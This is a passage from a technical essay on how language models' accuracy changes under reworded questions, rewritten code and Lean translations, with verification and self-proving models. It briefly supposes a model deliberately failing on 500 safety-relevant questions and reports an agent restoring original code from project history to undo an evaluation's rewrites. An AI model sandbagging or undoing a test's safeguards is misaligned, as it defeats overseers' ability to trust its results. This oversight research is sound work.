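A lower score on rewritten questions doesn't prove that unfamiliar wording caused the drop. The model's answers may vary by chance, and the rewriting may have changed the questions' meaning or made them harder. The original score may also have been too high because the model had memorised the test.

To rule out chance, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers to every wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness if they came from different wordings than if they came from the same one. Qwen3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA differed 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different ones. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement. Chance still has some effect even when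 a model always chooses the most likely token, because small irregularities in how the servers compute made repeated runs differ in up to 4.9% of cases.

Changes in meaning are harder to rule out. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they examined. If 3% of the rewordings changed the question, and these were spread evenly, about 22% of questions with eight rewordings would have at least one bad rewording, which is as large as the share of GSM8K questions with mixed results. But bad rewordings can't easily explain the differences between models, because all models received the same wordings. Four models whose accuracy on GSM8K differed by less than three points differed by up to 11 points in the share of questions they got right under every wording.

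GSM-Symbolic shows how rewriting a question can change its difficulty. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions with two extra conditions, which need more steps, and versions with a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

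| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning. The results for new names and numbers support this only weakly. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, lost almost no accuracy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant drop in only eight. It also points out that the new versions of the questions contain larger numbers, so some of the mistakes may be arithmetic errors.

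Chance also affects these scores, because 100 templates is a small sample. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates that a score based on 100 templates has a standard error of about 2.3 points, even with 20 versions of each, so o1-preview's loss of 3.3 points could easily be luck. Halving that error would take about 400 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops they report are not statistically significant under a different test that other researchers consider more appropriate.

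The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance. But the irrelevant remark changes more than the wording. People normally mention a detail because it matters, so a reader may take the remark that some kiwis are small as a hint to leave them out. The test shows that models from 2024 followed such hints too readily, which is a different weakness from difficulty with unfamiliar sentences.

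*Beyond Compression* (2026) separates several of these causes by testing each of 100 competition problems word for word, in three paraphrases, with three sets of changed numbers that preserve the digits, and in five other languages. The paraphrases keep the original answers, but the changed numbers give new ones, so a model can't get those versions right by reproducing a memorized answer.

Scoring can also create false errors. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which changes both the wording and the meaning of GSM8K problems, found that simple programs for extracting a model's final answer sometimes miss a correct one. It therefore adds a language model as a judge and averages at least five runs per problem.

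### Memorised originals

If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a model may have memorized their original wording. Rewording the questions then lowers the score, even if the new wording is ordinary language. The density ratio is extreme in this case, because the original text may occur thousands of times in the training data and the reworded text not at all.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the GSM-Symbolic study, 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than the centre of their scores on the new versions. In the July study by Faghih and colleagues, rewording lowered the average on GSM8K for all 13 models, but raised the average on TruthfulQA for five of them. GSM8K is one of the most widely copied benchmarks, so its questions are probably more likely to appear in training data. But maths problems also contain more details that rewording can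 make confusing, so this comparison can't show whether the explanation is right.

If memorisation is the cause, the score on the original wording would be inflated, and the score from the vote over rewordings may be closer to the model's true ability.

Outsiders can rarely find out what a model was trained on, because companies don't publish their training data. They can test whether a model predicts a benchmark's text suspiciously well, but this misses rewritten versions in the training data. *DVD* (2026) gives an example of a competition problem with its names, numbers and story changed. Seven existing detection methods missed it, and only the paper's own method recognized it. So nobody outside the company can calculate the density ratio between a set of rewordings and a released model's training data.

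A new benchmark avoids the problem for a while. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 newly written questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average was 86%. Each of the five solved every group at least once.

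Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent mistakes gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The consistency score also mixes repeated tries with variants, so it doesn't show how much the variants contribute. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed on it in four tries, which makes failures more common than on ordinary easy questions.

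Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting objects in a picture. For the text questions that supervisors would reword, the best models of late 2026 are therefore probably more reliable than the 86% suggests. The same is not true of weaker models. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

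### Stronger models

Stronger models' results usually vary less. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each on tracing faults to their root cause. The share of cases solved in some runs but not all fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol. The share solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points, so Sol mainly made fewer random mistakes. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems built from templates, found that its two weakest models were the most likely to solve one version of a problem and fail on another.

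Wording effects also shrink in some areas. Faghih and colleagues compared smaller and larger models from the same family on GSM8K and found that the share of problems solved under every wording always grew faster than accuracy. But with each step up in size, 5% of the problems, on average, became less accessible.

On MMLU, letting Qwen3 models reason before answering lowered accuracy by only three points on average over six model sizes, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 11 points. A quarter of the questions became more accessible and about a third became less so. For the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the share answered correctly under every wording fell by 23 points. A supervisor who switched to the reasoning version would have lost reliability on many questions while seeing only a small drop in average accuracy.

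These are small and medium-sized models, and today's best ones probably do better. A good enough model might answer every wording of every question correctly, which would make a reduction unnecessary. But showing this would raise the same problem of inferring worst-case error from an average.

### Training on rewrites

Adding rewritten questions to the training data is also a sensible way to deal with rare wordings. If the training and test sets contain wordings in the same proportions as the reduction will use, the wording no longer contributes to the density ratio.

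Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, has given mixed results. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition, generated from 50 templates. The model improved slightly on other problems with one extra condition but got worse on problems with two. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to translate from English into four languages, using sentences reworded with either common or rare words. On BLEU, a standard score that compares a translation with a human one, the common wordings gave better results for two of the languages and the rare wordings for the other two. Both experiments used small models, and training on larger amounts of more varied data might well give better results.

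Even ideal training would leave the other part of the density ratio unchanged. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and the developers add ten rewrites of each to the training data. The rewrites of question x are then 10 out of 10 million, still one in a million. If training lowers the average-case error from 0.1% to 0.01%, the model could still get 100 questions wrong in every wording. For any of those 100, every query the reduction makes would return a wrong answer.

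Choosing a different training distribution can't fix this. The rewordings of different questions don't overlap, so their total probabilities add up to at most 1. With a million questions, any distribution must give the rewordings of at least one question a total probability of no more than one in a million. A reduction that only rewords that question makes those rewordings, taken together, at least a million times as likely as they were in training, so c is at least a million.

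The bound guarantees an error of at most 5% on each of the million questions only if the average-case error is below 1 in 20 million. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the developers would need the model to answer about 60 million random questions without a mistake.

They could instead train the model only on rewordings of the question they care about, which would bring c down to 1 for that question. But all the rewordings have the same answer as the original, so whoever supplied the correct answer for the training data would already know what the reduction was supposed to find out.

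Permanents avoid this difficulty because the developers can train and test a solver on random matrices without knowing the permanent of the matrix they will ask about later. For 2 × 2 matrices over a large enough field, an average-case error of 0.01% limits the reduction's error to 0.03% on every matrix, whereas the same average-case error guarantees nothing for the million English questions.

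## Program code and formal proofs: where exact rewriting is possible

Program code avoids the disputes about synonyms, because the rules of the programming language fix what each line does. This short Python function works out the cost of an order:

```
def total(price, count):
    goods = price * count
    postage = count + 2
    return goods + postage
```

Three kinds of rewriting leave its results unchanged for all whole numbers:

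- We can rename a variable throughout, for example from "goods" to "a".
- We can swap the first two lines of the calculation, because neither uses the other's result.
- We can add a line whose result nothing uses.

Doing all three gives

```
def total(price, count):
    postage = count + 2
    spare = 7
    a = price * count
    return a + postage
```

For three items at 10 each, both versions return 35.

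*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta et al., 2026) defines an exact rewrite as one that gives the same value or the same error on every possible input, has the same outside effects, and stops whenever the original does. The restriction to whole numbers matters because if someone passes text to the function instead, both of the swapped lines can fail, and their order determines which error message appears. A careful rewriting program therefore has to check that each rule's conditions hold.

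### Why rules work when no general test can

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any given program M eventually stops, because a program that runs M and then returns 0 is equivalent to one that simply returns 0 if and only if M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every M.

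Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this to every nontrivial question about what a program does. East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* states it for sets of programs that contain either both or neither of any two equivalent programs. No program can always decide what belongs to such a set, unless the set is empty or contains all programs. The programs equivalent to our function form such a set, so no algorithm can always tell whether a given program is one of them.

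But we can still prove that particular programs are equivalent. Once someone has proved that a renaming rule is safe, it is safe in every program that meets its conditions. *HEC* (2025) uses equality saturation, which applies a list of rewriting rules to a program until they produce nothing new, and stores all the versions compactly in equivalence classes. If two programs end up in the same class, they behave identically on all inputs. If they don't, they may still be equivalent for a reason that the rules don't cover.

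Unlike chains of near-synonyms, exact rewrites don't drift, so a thousand of them are as safe as one.

### Every version computes the same function

Suppose we ask a model whether a function ever returns a negative number. We can rewrite the function without changing its behavior, ask about the new version, and use the model's answer unchanged, which gives us a usable operation and an exact recovery rule. But as with relabelled formulas, all the queries stay in the original function's orbit, so a model that misunderstands the function can get every one of them wrong.

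We get a true random self-reduction if we leave the code alone and change its input. This works for programs that compute low-degree polynomials over a finite field. Suppose a program should compute x² + 3x + 1 modulo 101 but contains a mistake that affects only x = 20. We draw a random number r, say 90, and run the program on 20 + r, 20 + 2r and 20 + 3r, which are 9, 99 and 88. The results are 8, 100 and 30. The recovery rule for polynomials of degree 2, which also worked for 2 × 2 permanents, gives

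3 × 8 − 3 × 100 + 30 = −246,

which is 57 modulo 101. This is the right answer, since 400 + 60 + 1 = 461 also leaves a remainder of 57. For x = 20, the reduction fails only when r is 0.

The solver can also be a language model that predicts what a program returns. If it is wrong on a fraction d of inputs, the reduction is wrong with probability at most 3d on any given input. We only need to know that the program computes a polynomial of degree at most 2. This is easy to see when the code consists of a few additions and multiplications, but by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program.

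Most programs have no such reduction. A program that sorts names or reads a web page doesn't compute a low-degree polynomial, and adding a random number to a web page has no useful meaning.

### How language models handle rewritten code

If a model answers correctly for one version of a program but not for an equivalent one, the model has made an error, whereas rewording an English question may change its meaning. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 models short Python functions and asked what each function returns for a given input. They then made two sets of changes to the functions. The first swapped operands or blocks of code, exchanged one type of loop for another, or added unused code. The second replaced the names with common ones from popular Python projects. They ran the new code to confirm that its outputs were unchanged.

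These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | Changed structure | Changed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |

GPT-5.2's large drop probably has more to do with memorization than with rewriting. In another test, Spiess and colleagues kept the code but added instructions to watch for data types and errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%, almost the same as its 76.0% on new inputs. It did very well only when the instructions, code and input were all original. The researchers don't draw this conclusion about memorization. They found that GPT-5.2 sometimes predicted an error where there was none, and left the rest of the drop unexplained.

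Mahmud and colleagues tested agents that repair bugs in whole software projects. They used 14 kinds of rewriting on 54 tasks, and compared 20 runs on the original project with runs on 20 rewritten versions. The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of four models, two agent programs and two benchmarks, significantly in six. The largest drop, 6.7 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Costs rose by up to 22.9%, even when the agents succeeded.

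Some of these rewrites were deliberately confusing. They added unused text or functions containing keywords from the bug report, and the copies misled one agent that searched for such a keyword. The researchers also did not prove that the rewrites were exact. They applied each kind to three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. That is strong evidence of exactness, but tests cover only some possible inputs.

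In one run, an agent using MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrites in the project's history and restored the original code. A random self-reduction would have hidden the original, but a rewritten program still contains everything needed to work out what the original did.

Older and smaller models can depend heavily on names. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tested models trained to repair programs and counted a success if any of ten attempts fixed the bug. Renaming local variables lowered the success rate by between 50.5% and 57.3%. Other changes, such as renaming a function's parameters, lowered it less. The results of 2025 studies also vary. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found a median drop of only 1.83% in one model after whole words were changed, for example by renaming variables. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites a 2025 paper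 by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which such changes made models' predictions of program outputs less stable.

Voting over rewritten versions of a program or proof should help with mistakes that depend on names and layout, and unlike rewriting in English, the rewriting adds no errors.

### Statements in Lean

In formal mathematics, a computer can check the arguments as well as run the code. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small and heavily tested program, checks every step of a proof. The definitions in its library, Mathlib, fix the meaning of each statement.

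We can restate a theorem exactly in Lean, for example by renaming its variables or turning "A and B" into "B and A". More generally, Lean can check a proof that two statements are equivalent.

A theorem's orbit under provable equivalence contains every other theorem, because any two theorems trivially imply each other. But we can't use this to replace P with a random theorem. To show that P is equivalent to an unrelated theorem Q, we would first have to prove P, and whether P is provable is what we wanted to find out.

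There is also evidence that no cleverer operation will work. In practice, we want to know whether a statement has a proof of at most a certain length that Lean can check within a certain time. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because the proof is a certificate, and it is NP-hard because satisfiability reduces to it. The statement "some choice of values makes this formula true" has a short proof if the formula is satisfiable and no proof otherwise (assuming that Lean's logic is consistent). Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem therefore implies that the problem has no non-adaptive random self-reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

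Code and formal statements compare as follows on the four requirements:

| | Rewritten programs | Inputs of a polynomial program | Restated theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Proven rewriting rules | Adding multiples of a random number | Provable equivalence |
| Same query distribution for every question | No | Yes | No |
| Exact recovery rule | Return the same answer | Interpolation | Return the same answer |
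| Low error on the queries | Testing this requires the answer we want | We can test on random inputs | Testing this requires the answer we want |

### Models that prove their answers

Proof checking can give a guarantee for every input without a random self-reduction. If a model supplies a valid proof with its answer, we don't need to know how often it is wrong on other questions.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the preprint of their 2025 conference paper on worst-case guarantees, develop this idea for "self-proving" models. The model gives an answer y to a question x and then tries to convince a verifier that y is right. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm that people have written and analysed. It must have two properties:

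- Completeness: for every x, some prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every x and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with probability greater than a small number s.

The model has only an average-case guarantee. Its verifiability, β, is the probability that it convinces the verifier of its answer when x is drawn from a stated distribution. On that distribution, the model is right at least β − s of the time. But soundness holds for every question, even against a prover with unlimited computing power and a full description of the verifier.

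Suppose, as before, that a million answers include 500 on which something dangerous depends. A model that deliberately fails on those 500 can leave them unproved, but it can almost never get a wrong answer accepted. This protection, unlike that of a random self-reduction, doesn't depend on the model's error rate or on the distribution of the questions. But it doesn't guarantee an answer. If the model can't prove its answer to some question, asking again may not help, while a random self-reduction would still recover the right answer.

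Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The proof consists of two whole numbers, here 1 and −1, for which

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The verifier checks this sum and checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A false answer always fails. For example, 51 fails because it doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no such sum can equal 1. The soundness error s is therefore zero.

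The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and the numbers went up to 10,000. The researchers compared four ways of training it:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that passed | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

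The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the greatest common divisor. Training with rewards took more than a month on one graphics processor, but it needs no examples of valid proofs beyond those used to get the model started.

The first model has the highest average accuracy, but about two of every 1,000 answers are wrong and nothing marks them. The last model leaves about 40 of every 1,000 without a valid proof, but the user knows which ones and can try again or use another method.

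Here the other method is easy, since any computer can run Euclid's algorithm, so the experiment only demonstrates the principle. Each model also learned a single task with its own verifier. The approach extends to any problem with an interactive proof, including every problem in PSPACE, but training a model to produce the proofs may be very hard. Amit and colleagues also count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving, with Lean as the verifier.

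### From English into Lean

To use Lean for a question in English, someone first has to translate it. Lean can't check this step, because it only receives the result. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points.) Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements:

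- The first requires the set to contain at least one point, and states that some x has a value f(x) at least as large as f(y) for every y. This is the intended theorem.
- The second leaves out the requirement. It is false, because a function on the empty set has no maximum.
- The third states that for every y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y). This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

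A proof of the third version would pass Lean's check but have nothing to do with maxima. The second version is in one sense the most literal, since the English sentence omits the condition that the set is nonempty. A good translator adds this condition because mathematicians take it for granted. The translation therefore has to capture what the author meant, which the words alone don't settle. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of an automatic system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

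*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often systems faithfully translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest systems.

| System | Well-formed | Judged faithful |
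|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and feedback from Lean | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Human reviewers examined all 67 of the second system's translations that were well-formed but rejected, and confirmed 54 as wrong (23.8% of all the statements). They also reviewed Aristotle, a 2025 system from the company Harmonic, on a random sample, and judged 47 of its 59 translations faithful.

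The newest models are probably much more than 83% accurate. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only four of their 54 rejected translations as real errors, and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 had graded two translations differently although Lean proved them equivalent. These figures are also uncertain, because Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work, nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

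Zhang and colleagues found that feedback from Lean raised the share of well-formed translations by 49.3 percentage points on average, but the share judged faithful by only 27.2. Almost half of the additional well-formed translations were therefore ones that Lean accepted but the judges did not consider the same statement as the original.

It can be hard to judge whether a Lean translation means the same as the English original. For example, one English statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so in Lean the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions without containing the identity, which makes the translation false. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Even on the sample of Aristotle's work, pairs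 of reviewers agreed only 76% to 91% of the time.

We could translate a question several times and try to prove in Lean that the translations are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that had passed their test and proved 113 pairs equivalent. The search for proofs was limited, so the other 70 may be equivalent too. But two translations that leave out the same condition can be equivalent and both wrong.

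Translation therefore brings back the average-case error that proof checking had removed. As with rewording, a model can have a low average error rate and still mistranslate a particular question every time.

Errors in translating textbook mathematics into formal statements are already rare, and experts can read a formal statement before relying on a proof of it. For a question such as whether a contract is fair, a proof would settle it only for people who accept the translator's definition of fairness.
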